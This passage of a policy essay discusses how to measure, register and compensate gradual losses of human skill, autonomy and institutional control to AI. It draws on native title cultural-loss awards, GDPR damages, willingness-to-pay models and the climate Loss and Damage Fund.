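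Overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked 8th of 24 when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may pick prominent risks outside their field, or may care about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The gap is weak evidence that the scale undervalues lost judgement, because all 272 experts could name overreliance as a concern but only the 111 with expertise in it rated its severity. Asking the same people both questions, with and without a column for lost skill and control, would be a better test.

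Harm to AI systems themselves also lacked a suitable column, but the study handled it more cautiously. Experts struggled to fit this risk into the ten areas, and the study left their ratings out of its main charts, with a warning not to take low scores to mean that the risk was unimportant. A milder version of that warning seems appropriate for the severity ratings of lost agency.

The study's severity ratings also don't capture how losses add up. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the study's results, explains that experts who foresaw several types of harm were to use the highest severity level among them. A risk that causes substantial harm in one area therefore gets the same rating as one that causes substantial harm in all ten. This avoids double counting, but if a society lost a little skill, a little privacy and a little control over its institutions, the rating would reflect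 only the largest of those losses.

### A score from 0 to 1

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, contains what looks like a more direct approach. It represents humanity's effective agency at a given time as a single quantity:

$$H_{\text{agency}}(t) \in [0,1]$$

A score of 0 means that people have no meaningful agency, and 1 means that they have strong, effective influence. The score depends on whether people can, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. They don't need to supervise every action to score well.

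*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the quantity "conceptual shorthand" and gives no method for calculating it, so it would be unfair to criticise it as a finished measure. It has no calibrated scale and no threshold for danger. It also leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can contest. Anyone assigning a number would have to settle those questions first, because the answers change what the number means. For example, a town where every resident can contest half of the decisions that AI makes might score 0.5, but so might a town where half of the residents can contest all of them and the rest can contest none.

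How the parts are combined matters just as much. Suppose the housing office scores 0.9 for unaided skill, 0.9 for autonomy and 0 for institutional control, because its contract forbids staff to change a ranking. The average is 0.6, which sounds tolerable, but the product is 0. Averaging allows skill to make up for a lack of control, which multiplying rules out. Multiplying is closer to the truth for the family at the bottom of the list, though a member of staff who still enjoys using her judgement might prefer averaging.

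Subtracting scores is also a problem. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in one decade and a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 in another are equal losses of agency only if a tenth means the same thing all along the scale, and without calibration nobody knows whether it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about another of its quantities, the gap between what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. It accepts that putting a number on the gap would require fixed definitions in a common unit, which don't exist.

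Two features of the approach are still useful for a register. It lists agency, human survival and the capacities of civilisation separately, without adding them up. It also distinguishes how much agency people have now from the chance that they will avoid losing it for good. Two countries could both score 0.3, even if one had the staff, records and legal powers to take decisions back within a year and the other had none of these. The score alone would not distinguish them, so a register also needs the separate field for reversibility.

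A minister may still want one figure for the whole country. A count would be safer than a score, because a count has a unit everyone understands. For example, "Of 200 hospitals, 140 passed last year's outage drill" covers only one item of loss, but the minister can ask about the other 60.

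## Putting a sum of money on the loss

A hospital can rank its losses without pricing them, but someone who sues over a loss has to ask for a sum, and a court that upholds the claim has to set one. Courts have already set sums for lost culture and lost control over personal data, and their reasoning is a guide to what a claim for lost agency would need.

### The case for a price and the case against

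The main argument for a price is that people who need a figure tend to enter zero when they don't have one. Say the hospital's weekly day of unaided work costs $200,000 a year. If a cost-benefit analysis has no line for unaided skill, the day will fail it, just as if the skill were worth nothing, much as insurers assign no value to belongings that have no market price.

A recent Australian case shows how large the omission can be. The Yindjibarndi people of Western Australia claimed compensation for mining and exploration licences covering 563 square kilometres of their land. The court put their economic loss at A$136,757 before interest, or about A$2.40 a hectare, according to *Australian Indigenous group appeals compensation ruling over Fortescue’s mining impact* (Burton, 2026). It awarded another A$150 million for cultural loss.

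One objection to pricing a loss is that a price seems to imply that money can make up for it. The judge accepted that to the Yindjibarndi the loss of the land is like the death of a child, and no parent would regard a payment as making up for that. People may also treat a price as permission. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. A firm that paid each paralegal $1,000 for her lost drafting skill might likewise feel free to stop training anyone.

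An assessor can sometimes avoid naming an exact price. The hospital's directors only have to decide whether unaided skill is worth at least $200,000 a year to them, which is easier than deciding exactly what it is worth. If a claimant wants compensation, a rough figure seems better than an automatic zero, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

### What people would pay and what they would accept

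Economists have two ways to price something that nobody sells. One, *revealed preference*, infers the price from what people do. If translators take jobs that pay $3,000 a year less because they can translate from scratch there, working that way is probably worth at least $3,000 a year to them. This only works if they have a choice. If the only work a translator can find is correcting machine output, taking it reveals very little about how much they value translating from scratch.

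*Stated preference* means asking people. OpenAI's survey question about trading headcount for agents was an example, though it concerned the value of having AI and not what people lose by using it. A survey about the paralegal's skill could put the question in two ways:

1. Your firm is about to hand all drafting to AI. You can keep your skill by paying for a weekly class in which you draft unaided. What is the most you would pay per year?
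2. Your contract entitles you to that class for free. Your firm wants to buy you out of it, and you would then lose your skill. What is the least you would accept per year?

The first answer is her willingness to pay and the second is her willingness to accept. Both concern the same skill, but there is a good reason for them to differ. In a simple model, her well-being is $\ln y + a$ with the skill and $\ln y$ without it, where $y$ is her yearly income and $a$ is how much the skill matters to her. The most she would pay, $P$, and the least she would accept, $A$, then satisfy

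$$\ln(y-P)+a=\ln y, \qquad \ln(y+A)=\ln y+a$$

which gives

$$P=y\,(1-e^{-a}), \qquad A=y\,(e^{a}-1)$$

With an income of $50,000, the results are:

| How much the skill matters ($a$) | Would pay | Would accept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $4,800 | $5,300 | 1.1 |
| 1 | $31,600 | $85,900 | 2.7 |
| 2 | $43,200 | $319,500 | 7.4 |

A person's wealth limits what she can pay to prevent a loss, but she could ask for any amount as compensation for it. The gap between the two sums is therefore small for a minor loss and very large for one that would change her life.

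In experiments, people ask more to give up even a trivial item than others will pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave some participants a coffee mug. The typical owner wanted about $7 for it, and the typical buyer offered about $3. Income can't explain that gap, and the usual explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Plott and Zeiler (2005) made the gap disappear by training participants in the bidding procedure, so some of it may come from confusion about how the bidding works. But mugs are easy to replace, and Horowitz and McConnell (2002), who reviewed 45 studies, found that the gap tends to be wider for things people don't ordinarily buy and sell, which would include a skill built up over twenty years.

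The result can depend on the question. For example, five paralegals might be willing to pay $0, $200, $400, $600 and $1,800 a year to keep the class. Asked instead what they would accept to give it up, four might say $500, $2,000, $4,000 and $9,000, and the fifth might say that no sum would be enough. The median is $400 for the first question and $4,000 for the second. The second set of answers has no mean unless the analyst leaves out the fifth paralegal, who may well have the most to lose.

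Whether to ask people what sum they would accept for a loss or what they would pay to prevent it depends on who is entitled to what. If the paralegals have a right to keep practising, the firm should have to offer a sum they would accept. If the firm may organise the work as it likes, the paralegals have to pay to keep their practice. A survey can't settle who has the right, so that legal or moral question has to be answered before the economic one. The assessor should also ask early, because someone who has already stopped caring about a skill will accept a small sum for losing it.

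### How Australian courts value a lost connection to land

Native title is the set of rights in land that Indigenous groups hold under their own laws and customs and that Australian law recognises. A group can claim compensation if a government act, such as granting a mining lease, ends or weakens those rights. The High Court set out how to calculate this compensation in *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019), a case about the township of Timber Creek. Judges assess economic loss and cultural loss separately and then add them.

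The calculation of economic loss starts from the freehold value, which is what a buyer would pay to own the land outright. In *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)*, Burley (2026) valued exclusive native title (which includes the right to keep others out) at the full freehold value and non-exclusive title at half. He then made percentage deductions, because a mining licence suppresses native title only until the licence expires.

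The Yindjibarndi had proposed a very different measure. They argued that mining companies in the region typically agree to pay traditional owners a royalty of about 0.5 per cent, which came to more than A$800 million over the life of the mine. This resembles willingness to accept, since it starts from what owners get for their consent. The judge held that the law ties economic loss to the value of the land, and that the claimants' experts hadn't proved the royalty figure anyway.

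Cultural loss covers the weakening of a group's connection to its land and the loss of spiritual sustenance from it. It has no market price, so the judge has to decide what the Australian community would regard as a fair award. The High Court called this a "social judgment". The award doesn't measure willingness to pay or willingness to accept, because the judge doesn't ask the claimants to name a price.

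The figures below come from the judgments, Burton, and *Federal Court delivers record cultural loss award* by Zillmann, Doyle and colleagues. The last two rows are simple divisions, and for McArthur River they use the award before a deduction.

| | Timber Creek (2019) | McArthur River (2026) | Yindjibarndi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1.27 km² in a township | 130.7 km² with a mine and a port | 563 km², of which the mine project takes up 135 km² |
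| Native title | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive | Partly exclusive |
| Economic loss, before interest | A$320,250 | A$743,408 | A$136,757 |
| Cultural loss | A$1.3 million | A$54 million | A$150 million |
| Cultural loss per km² | A$1.02 million | A$0.46 million | A$0.27 million, or A$1.11 million if the mine project alone counts |
| Cultural loss as a multiple of economic loss | 4 | 81 | About 1,100 |

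Zillmann and colleagues point out that the multiple has risen each time. One reason may be that the price of land and people's connection to it can move in opposite directions. The High Court suggested that people may feel less connected to land that others have already built on, which is also the land that fetches a high price. Remote land is cheap, but a group's connection to it may be unbroken. Wages could mislead an assessor in the same way if hardly anyone pays for the skills that matter most to a community.

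### The McArthur River award

The McArthur River mine produces zinc, lead and silver in the Northern Territory. Its owner diverted part of the river to convert the mine to open-cut. The diversion cut through the path of a Snake Dreaming, an ancestral being whose route gives the land its meaning. The Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra peoples sought at least A$225 million for cultural loss.

Much of what they had lost was a form of agency. Banks-Smith (2026), in *Davey v Northern Territory of Australia (No 5)*, listed their inability to stop the disturbance, look after the land and pass on knowledge of it to their children. Even the senior custodians had to ask permission to enter their own country. The mine sometimes allowed supervised visits, but people couldn't properly practise their culture while being watched.

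The Northern Territory suggested that the court could infer how the claimants valued such damage from benefits they had accepted in the past, including vehicles that some of them received in connection with harm to sacred sites. Banks-Smith did not find this revealed-preference approach useful, because her task was to assess the loss objectively. The claimants had also hardly chosen freely, since the consultations about sacred sites gave them no power to stop the project.

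The judge wrote that reasonable judges might arrive at different sums from the same evidence because they had "no algorithm, no tariff and little precedent" to go by. She settled on A$60 million, then took off 10 per cent because the claimants had signed an agreement with the mine's owner in December 2025 that gave them certain benefits. Her reasons show both the loss and the deduction, as a loss register should, so a reader can disagree with one and accept the other.

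Nobody outside the case can check that deduction against the terms of the agreement. In September 2026, Banks-Smith, in *Davey v Northern Territory of Australia (No 8)*, kept the confidential terms secret until February 2046. The mine's owner had argued that publishing them could weaken its position in talks with other groups. Agreed prices would be useful evidence for later cases, but the companies that pay them have a reason to hide them. Firms that settle claims over AI would probably have the same reason.

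### How the Yindjibarndi judge reached A$150 million

The iron ore company Fortescue began mining at its Solomon Hub in 2012 without an agreement with the Yindjibarndi. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026) gives each side's figure for cultural loss. The claimants asked for A$1 billion, the state proposed A$5–10 million, and Fortescue proposed no more than A$8 million. The highest figure was 200 times the lowest, although the parties all accepted the same High Court method.

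The judge first had to establish what the connection to the land consisted of. He visited the mine and heard some of the evidence on the land itself, from Yindjibarndi witnesses and from experts in anthropology and archaeology. Fortescue's own documents listed 240 heritage places from which it had removed artefacts, and the mine had completely destroyed 124 of them. Stanley Warrie, an elderly man, wept when he saw the site.

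The judge counted as harms the Yindjibarndi's loss of access, their inability to teach young people on the land, and their shared sense of powerlessness at being unable to look after it. He would not compensate them separately for the fact that Fortescue had entered without permission, because that risked paying twice for one infringement. But he counted the spiritual harm of no longer being able to protect the land or decide who might enter it. A housing office that can't change its own rankings has lost something comparable, though it has no spiritual connection for a court to assess.

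The judge did not include in the award the bitter split in the community over whether to make a deal with Fortescue. The claimants blamed the company for the split, but he found that they had not proved the causal link. He also found that, in any case, the law provides compensation for the grant of the mining licences, which did not include the negotiations. An award can therefore leave out a real harm because it resulted from events surrounding the compensable act rather than from the act itself.

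The judge also considered how long the loss would last and what remained. The Yindjibarndi have other land where they can practise their customs, and many had moved to the town of Roebourne decades before the mine. But the land had been almost untouched, and damage to one part harms the whole. The High Court had compared this kind of harm to punching holes in a painting, and the judge wrote that the mine was a vast hole in this one. He made only a very slight deduction for the eventual return of the mine site, which may not happen until 2100, and a significant one for the land around it.

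Finally, he compared the case with earlier awards. Timber Creek's rate per hectare would give about A$576 million for the whole area, which he rejected as excessive, and about A$139 million for the mine project alone. He insisted that such comparisons were only a rough check. His award is close to the second figure, but he states it in a single sentence after 27 paragraphs on the relevant factors, without deriving it from that figure or anything else.

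In its *Notice of Appeal* (2026), the State of Western Australia calls the award "manifestly excessive" and objects that the judge did not adequately explain a sum 115 times the one awarded in Timber Creek. It also argues that he counted rights of ownership as part of the cultural loss, which could compensate the claimants twice. The Yindjibarndi have appealed too, because they want a royalty-based measure and compensation for the division in their community. Fortescue became the third party to appeal (McNamara, 2026, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling*). It has already paid, but the appeals could still change the sum.

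The state is right that a step is missing between the reasons and the number. But an appeal court is unlikely to find a formula for that step, and the only way to avoid it is to award nothing for culture. The method's strength is that it makes a judge hear the people affected, decide which harms to include and explain those decisions in public. The first court to value a loss of agency to AI would have to do all this without an earlier award for comparison.

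### A culture claim that failed

Alaska Natives got a different result after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Prince William Sound in 1989. Exxon settled their claims over the fish and game they could no longer harvest. But in 1994 a federal judge, H. Russel Holland, rejected their claim for harm to their way of life, in which gathering and sharing wild food held communities together. He reasoned that culture lies in the mind and heart, and that an oil spill can't destroy it unless people lose the will to live by it.

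An appeals court upheld the result in 1997 on a narrower ground. Someone who sues over harm to a public resource has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and all Alaskans had the right to live off the land and sea. In the court's view, the Natives might have suffered more than others, but their injury was not of a different kind.

Economists put a price on part of the damage. For the state of Alaska, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues asked a sample of American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003) reports a median answer of $31, or $2.8 billion across the country. The researchers chose this question because it gives a more cautious figure than asking what compensation people would accept, even though the public could argue that it already owned the coast. The survey valued the loss to people who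 would never see Prince William Sound, but the people who lived off it recovered nothing for their culture.

The contrast with Australia comes mostly from the law rather than from how much each group lost. Australian law gives native title to a particular group and provides for compensation when someone impairs it. The Alaska Natives had to rely on a right they shared with everybody else in the state.

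Holland's reasoning would be a problem for most claims about AI, because skill and judgement are clearly in the mind. A software company could say that it took nothing from the paralegal, who is free to draft leases by hand every evening. She could reply that skills, like cultures, need occasions for practice. If the firm gives all its drafting to software and no other firm will hire her to do it by hand, being willing to practise won't bring her clients. That seems a good reply, but the Alaska Natives could have made much the same one about a beach covered in oil.

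### Loss of control over personal data

European data-protection law comes closer to AI because it compensates people for losses that leave no physical trace. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation to compensation, even if the damage isn't financial. The preamble lists loss of control over personal data as an example.

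The EU Court of Justice has worked out what that means in a series of cases. In 2023 it held that a claimant must show damage and a causal link as well as a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious. In case C-200/23, decided in October 2024, a Bulgarian agency had published a company document online that contained a shareholder's personal details, and had refused to take it down. The court ruled that losing control of one's data even for a limited time can count as damage. The claimant has to prove that she suffered such damage, however slight, but not that it had further consequences.

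Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this to Facebook in November 2024. Strangers had entered random telephone numbers into a Facebook search function and matched them to users, and in 2021 the data of about 533 million people appeared online. A court in Bonn awarded one user €250, but he lost on appeal. The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back, holding that loss of control was itself damage, even if nobody had misused the data and the user had felt no particular fear. It suggested about €100 might be appropriate.

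Later rulings have been similar. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man because it had allowed his internet address to be sent to Meta in the United States, leaving him unsure what would happen to his data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in case C-655/23 that fear or annoyance can also count as damage if the person proves it and the breach caused it. But in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused damages for loss of control alone under an older British law, because that law required proof of financial loss or distress.

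These cases show that a court can compensate someone for lost control without finding lost income, injury or damaged property. But control over data is much narrower than autonomy or institutional control. A Facebook user whose phone number leaks can still think and choose as well as before, and the man who let a chatbot decide about a job may have kept all his data private. Courts can also set a modest standard sum for a leaked phone number because such leaks are much alike, whereas losses of judgement can range from trivial to life-changing.

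### What an award needs

In each successful claim, an identified person or group held the thing that was lost and had a legal right to it. Someone was liable, and the loss came from an act with a date and limits, such as the grant of a lease or the publication of a document.

A party can be liable without having done anything wrong. Under the GDPR, somebody must have broken the rules, but the damage to Yindjibarndi land was legal and had government approval. Fortescue had to pay because a state law makes the holder of a mining licence liable for native title compensation. A legislature could do the same for AI, for example by making an agency that automates its decisions liable to compensate people who no longer get explanations. Without such a law, claimants would have to show that someone breached a duty to them.

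Here is how some invented losses might fare:

| Loss | Holder | Right | Liable party | Bounded act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families can't get their housing rank explained | Each applicant | In the EU, data-protection law may entitle them to an explanation | The town | A refusal on a known date |
| A hospital can't run a service without its AI supplier | The hospital | Only if the contract promised a way to leave | The supplier | A failure to hand over records |
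| The paralegal can no longer draft alone | The paralegal | Usually none | Unclear, since she and the firm both chose the software | None, only two years of daily use |
| A man takes a job because a chatbot told him to | The man | Perhaps one against misleading advice | Perhaps the chatbot's maker | One conversation, if it decided the matter |
| Citizens lose influence as the state comes to need them less | Everyone | Their legal rights may be unchanged | No single party | None |

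The families have the best claim. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice has ruled that a score can fall under these rules if its recipient relies heavily on it, even if a human formally makes the decision. A family that asked for an explanation and got none would still have to prove damage. At €100 each, 300 families would receive €30,000, which might be less than the town saves by not employing anyone to explain the rankings.

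The hospital's claim depends on what it wrote into its contract. If the supplier had promised to return all records in a usable form within 30 days, the hospital could point to a broken promise and to the cost of working around it. That would cover only part of the loss of institutional control. The supplier never promised to keep the hospital's doctors in practice, and the hospital itself decided to let them stop.

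Lost skill is hard to claim for, as the paralegal's case shows. Even if tests showed that AI had weakened her skill, they wouldn't show that anyone owed it to her. She also accepted the software and benefited from it, so a court that found she had a right would probably still deduct something, as the McArthur River judge did for benefits under the agreement. The man with the job offer has a similar difficulty, because he asked the chatbot for advice and was free to ignore it.

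A court can sometimes assess gradual losses. The Yindjibarndi case concerned 36 leases and licences granted over several years, and the judge assessed their cultural effect together. He could do so because each grant was a formal act with a date and a map. When a benefits agency hands over twenty types of decision to AI in five years, each handover could leave a similar record, such as a contract or a change in procedure. If the law made the agency liable, a court could consider the handovers together. It could not do that for a habit that spread through a profession without anyone deciding on it.

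Gradual disempowerment meets only one of these conditions, that somebody suffers the loss. What is lost would belong to everybody, as the Alaska coast did, and no single party would have caused the loss. A public fund might pay for such a loss without finding anyone liable, but a court could not.

People can create some of the missing conditions in advance. A union could negotiate a clause that gives every paralegal ten hours of unaided drafting a month, and a payment for each hour the firm withholds. The paralegal would have a right, the firm would be liable, and each withheld hour would be a breach with a date. The payment would not measure what the skill is worth to her, but both sides would have agreed on it while she could still draft a lease and knew what she was being asked to give up.

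## Turning a record into a response

The union's clause protects the paralegal's skill with ten hours of unaided drafting and compensates her if the firm withholds those hours. A loss register could support either response, but each needs different evidence, so an assessor should find out what the record is for before deciding what to measure.

### Four purposes

*Prevention* stops a loss from happening or getting worse. *Restoration* gives people back what they lost, or something close to it. *Recognition* publicly acknowledges that people lost something that mattered. *Compensation* gives people money, or something else of value, in place of what they can't get back.

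This table is a proposal for matching the evidence to the purpose:

| Purpose | What the assessor has to establish | What the assessor can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The baseline, the trend and how much time is left to act | A price, and proof of who is to blame |
| Restoration | What people want back, and who can still teach or rebuild it | A price for the loss, though not the cost of the repair |
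| Recognition | What happened, in the words of the people it happened to, and who should acknowledge it | A figure for the size of the loss |
| Compensation | Who lost what, what caused it, who should pay and how much | Almost nothing |

Suppose a hospital has ten clinicians who can work without AI, loses two of them a year and needs eight in an outage. Those figures are enough to justify training an eleventh. To get money from its software supplier, the hospital would also have to prove that the supplier caused the decline and owed it compensation. If it spent two years on that before training anyone, it would have six such clinicians left, two fewer than it needs.

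One purpose can also interfere with another. For example, a town that expects families to sue may refuse to acknowledge that they lost anything.

Different groups may want different responses, too. The Scottish Government describes a study in north-central Bangladesh in which people rated what mattered in their lives on a five-point scale. Younger people put more weight on education and older people on health, and women rated mental health higher than men did. In the housing office, the staff might want paid time to practise ranking by hand, while the families might want someone to explain the rankings, so the assessor should ask both groups.

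### Climate responses and possible AI counterparts

The climate cases below are real, and the AI counterparts are proposals.

**Prevention.** The Uru Murato, an Indigenous people in Bolivia, live on the shores of Lake Poopó, where they fish and make handicrafts from water plants. Drought and poor water management have shrunk the lake and forced people to leave for the cities, which puts their language at risk. According to the Scottish Government, the World Food Programme installed nearly 30 kilometres of water pipes, 31 solar-powered pumps and two handicraft centres. Fewer people then left, which helped to preserve the culture by keeping more speakers of the language together.

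Protected unaided practice, such as the hospital's one day in five without AI, would work similarly, by maintaining the conditions in which people keep a skill. Its success would depend partly on whether the staff accept it. UNFCCC reports that cost, governance and social acceptability all affect how well measures to protect land work, and doctors who thought the unaided day was pointless would probably find ways around it.

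**Restoration.** The Labrador Inuit in Canada traditionally hunt caribou, which have become scarce. Moose are moving into some caribou habitat as the climate warms, so the Nunatsiavut government supports workshops where First Nations hunters from the Northwest Territories teach the Inuit to hunt and process moose. The Inuit can keep hunting for food, but they still lose part of their traditional diet and practices.

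For skills lost to AI, the equivalent response is retraining, which may also need a teacher from somewhere else. If everyone at the housing office who could rank applicants by hand has retired, the town could borrow an officer from a town that never bought the software. Someone also has to pay for the retraining. The Scottish Government reports that people in coastal Bangladesh have found ways to cope with almost every non-economic loss, such as replanting trees after a cyclone, but that these rarely restore what they had and often cost them extra. Similarly, a paralegal who practises drafting in the evenings uses her own time to regain the skill, so the firm should give her paid hours for it.

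**Recognition.** With money from the Scottish Government, Pacific communities facing displacement met in Fiji and chose which projects to fund. One project protects traditional knowledge through storytelling and conversations between generations. This is partly restoration, but it also lets people record what they are losing. The UNFCCC similarly recommends inventories of cultural heritage.

A town council would respond poorly if it only acknowledged publicly what its housing software took from families and published their testimony, because it can still give them an explanation. This kind of recognition makes more sense for something nobody can bring back, such as a translator's trade after the last agency has stopped paying for translation from scratch.

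**Compensation.** Salt in the groundwater makes it hard for some Hindus in Bangladesh to grow the flowers and fruit they offer in the Puja, a ritual, and many now buy them. Money could cover the price, but the Scottish Government points out that money wouldn't restore the value of growing them oneself.

A levy on AI contracts could raise money without proof of which supplier caused which loss. If forty towns each spend $300,000 a year on ranking software, a 2 per cent levy raises $240,000 a year. The money could go to people whose trade has gone, as compensation, or to courses, as restoration. A flat levy gives towns no reason to keep their staff in practice, but a discount for towns that pass an annual drill with the software off would.

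### Whether recognition has brought money

Governments first named non-economic losses in a decision in 2012. Ten years later, they agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD), the best test so far of whether the category leads to action.

FRLD's *Overview of the Barbados Implementation Modalities* (2026), a presentation on the fund's start-up phase, lists responses to both economic and non-economic loss among the activities the fund can pay for, but shows no separate funding line for non-economic loss. The same three funding criteria apply to both: projects should be country-led, have clear expected results and fit with other national efforts. The only reserved share is at least 50 per cent for small island states and the least developed countries. A government could therefore apply for money to save a burial ground, but it would compete with applications for roads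 and water systems.

The fund launched its first call for proposals at COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. It had $250 million for the start-up phase, to be given in grants of $5 million to $20 million. By the end of June 2026 it had received 176 requests totaling $2.8 billion. The average request was about $15.9 million, so the $250 million would pay for about 15 of them. Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) reports that pledges to the fund totaled $822 million, and allAfrica's *Who Qualifies for Loss and Damage Funding?* (2026) reports that only a fraction of the pledged money has arrived.

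As of early December 2026, the fund's board has approved no requests. United Nations University had expected the first approvals in July, if everything went to plan. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that requests from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti were ready, but the board did not consider them. It allocated another $92 million for a "starter package" of requests and moved its next meeting from October to 15–18 December. Board members from developed countries had wanted to wait even longer.

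Then, in late August, floods in Nepal killed more than 1,400 people. Nepal asked for $20 million, the most a country can request for one project. The board held an emergency meeting in October and set the money aside, which it had never done for any country. But The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) reports that Nepal still has to submit a proposal for approval, with no firm timetable. Nepal's $2.7 billion estimate of its losses covers infrastructure damage and economic losses. The 0.7 per cent in Carbon Brief's headline is therefore the request as a share of a total that does not appear to put any value on lost lives or traditions.

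The next climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 and did little to change this. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that developing countries wanted governments to tell the board to work out how to pay quickly after a disaster. They also wanted a clear call for developed countries to contribute more. The European Union, Canada, Britain and New Zealand initially argued that the board needed no guidance. The final text does not explicitly mention rapid payments and no longer includes a sentence on the importance of "adequate and predictable resources".

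Recognition has so far given non-economic loss a definition and a place in the fund's mandate, but no money from the fund. The fund has paid nothing for economic losses either, so the category hasn't necessarily failed. The first approved projects will be a better test. In July the board asked for a breakdown of requests by theme, which might show how many concern culture, language or identity.

Other organisations have acted in the meantime, but they probably did not need the UN's category to do so. Participants at the meeting in Fiji found the distinction between economic and non-economic loss foreign and unhelpful, but still agreed on what to fund.

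### What governments gained and lost by excluding liability

Developing countries have long argued that rich countries are responsible for loss and damage. The United States and others blocked steps that could have made them liable. Governments settled the dispute when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The accompanying decision says that Article 8, on loss and damage, "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

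In return, developing countries got a permanent article on loss and damage in a treaty that the United States was willing to join. Without the exclusion, they might have got no article at all. But because of the exclusion, nobody can use Article 8 to demand payment. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, and Climate Funds Update (2026) notes that the 2023 Dubai decision that launched it did not settle how to secure enough money. Developing countries now have to bargain over wording, and at the July board meeting they insisted on "urging" new contributions, while developed countries preferred "encouraging" them.

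The exclusion of liability applies only to Article 8, and it did not end the argument about who owes what. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state may owe reparation under general international law if it breaches its climate obligations and the breach has a sufficiently direct and certain causal link to the harm. Loss and Damage Collaboration's *Rapid Reaction* used the opinion to argue that developed countries should bring their fair share of money to COP30.

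AI suppliers and their customers might ask for a similar exclusion, under which nobody could use a register entry as evidence in court. This could make organisations more honest in their entries. A hospital would have less reason to hide that it can't run a service without its supplier, and a town could admit that its staff don't understand their own rankings. But a family that needed that admission to win its case couldn't use it.

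A narrower exclusion, also only a proposal, could protect what staff say and do in a drill and leave existing rights intact, including any right to an explanation. It should also come with a fixed contribution, such as the levy. Developing countries accepted the climate exclusion in 2015 without a binding commitment to pay, and they are still trying to get one.

### Who could hear a claim

Serdeczny and colleagues propose an independent body that would take claims from individuals and communities as well as states. This would help people whose government won't represent them or caused part of the harm, as in Douala, where officials planned to demolish homes that had flooded.

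Countries, by contrast, apply to the fund through their governments or accredited institutions. The fund's agreement with the World Bank, its interim trustee, provides for recipients with safeguards equivalent to those of the large development banks, a standard few villages could meet. In the analysis that allAfrica carried, Sakshi and Guy Jackson argue that communities should have direct access to the money. They also warn against deciding who is "particularly vulnerable" by country, since people at risk of irreversible harm may live in a country that isn't on the list.

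People who lose agency to AI can often complain only to the organisation that bought the software. The paralegal would have to complain to the firm that gave her drafting to an AI assistant, and the families to the housing office. An independent body would need to accept claims from groups, because each person's loss may be small. It would also need the power to see records, since the families don't have the software's logs. Several existing institutions could do part of this work.

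Regulators can often demand records, and data-protection authorities in the EU already handle complaints from individuals. Those authorities could take up a complaint from the families that they were given no explanation. But regulators can act only when a law has been broken, and a hospital that lets its doctors get out of practice may not have broken one.

Professional bodies know which skills matter and could make unaided practice a condition of keeping a licence. They also have an interest in protecting their members from cheaper competition, so patients might reasonably doubt a medical college that said every skill was essential.

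*Unions* can gather testimony from people who are afraid to complain alone. But they represent one side, so they should bring claims rather than decide them. A staff union also doesn't represent the families on the housing list, though a tenants' association could.

*Auditors* can run drills and plant errors, but the organisation they are testing usually pays them, and they have no power to order a remedy.

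Dividing the job would probably work best. Suppose a tenants' association makes a claim for 300 families. An auditor tests the housing staff, who correctly predict the effect of a changed fact in only six of 20 cases. An ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints, then finds that the families have lost the ability to contest their rankings and recommends that the town employ someone to explain them. The town has 60 days to reply in public. Ombudsmen can usually only recommend, which is enough for recognition and sometimes for restoration. Forcing the town to pay compensation would still take a court or a new law.

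None of these bodies suits the man who let a chatbot decide about a job. He has no employer or town hall to complain about, and the company that runs the chatbot may be in another country. A consumer regulator could look for a pattern across many users, but his own case would probably be recorded in the register and get no response.

### When recording a loss makes it acceptable

A register could make losses easier to accept. The hospital might enter "two fewer clinicians" every year, and its directors might come to assume that somebody is handling the decline. Listing a loss early can also make it look inevitable. If a town lists hand ranking as an expected loss before it buys the software, the staff may stop asking whether they could keep ranking by hand.

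The Scottish Government quotes a related warning from climate researchers that pricing non-economic losses risks "commodifying incommensurable values" and ignoring whatever has no price. Leaving out money doesn't remove the problem, because a ranking or a set of weights can also make a loss look settled. The Scottish Government also cites Preston, who argues that all four of the UN's valuation methods let experts or officials decide, at least implicitly, what counts and how much.

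The main reply to this objection is that people also accept losses that nobody records, usually because they don't notice them. Planners who looked only at income were no less willing to accept the islanders' losses. Still, the objection is a good reason to design the register so that recording a loss doesn't by itself close the case. Each entry could name someone responsible for responding and a level at which they must act. If the hospital falls to nine clinicians, for example, its directors would have to train another or publish their reasons for not doing so. An entry could also state that the people affected do not accept the loss. These rules won't stop directors from publishing the same excuse every year, so a regulator would have to set a minimum for abilities that a hospital must not lose.

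### A category without money or duties

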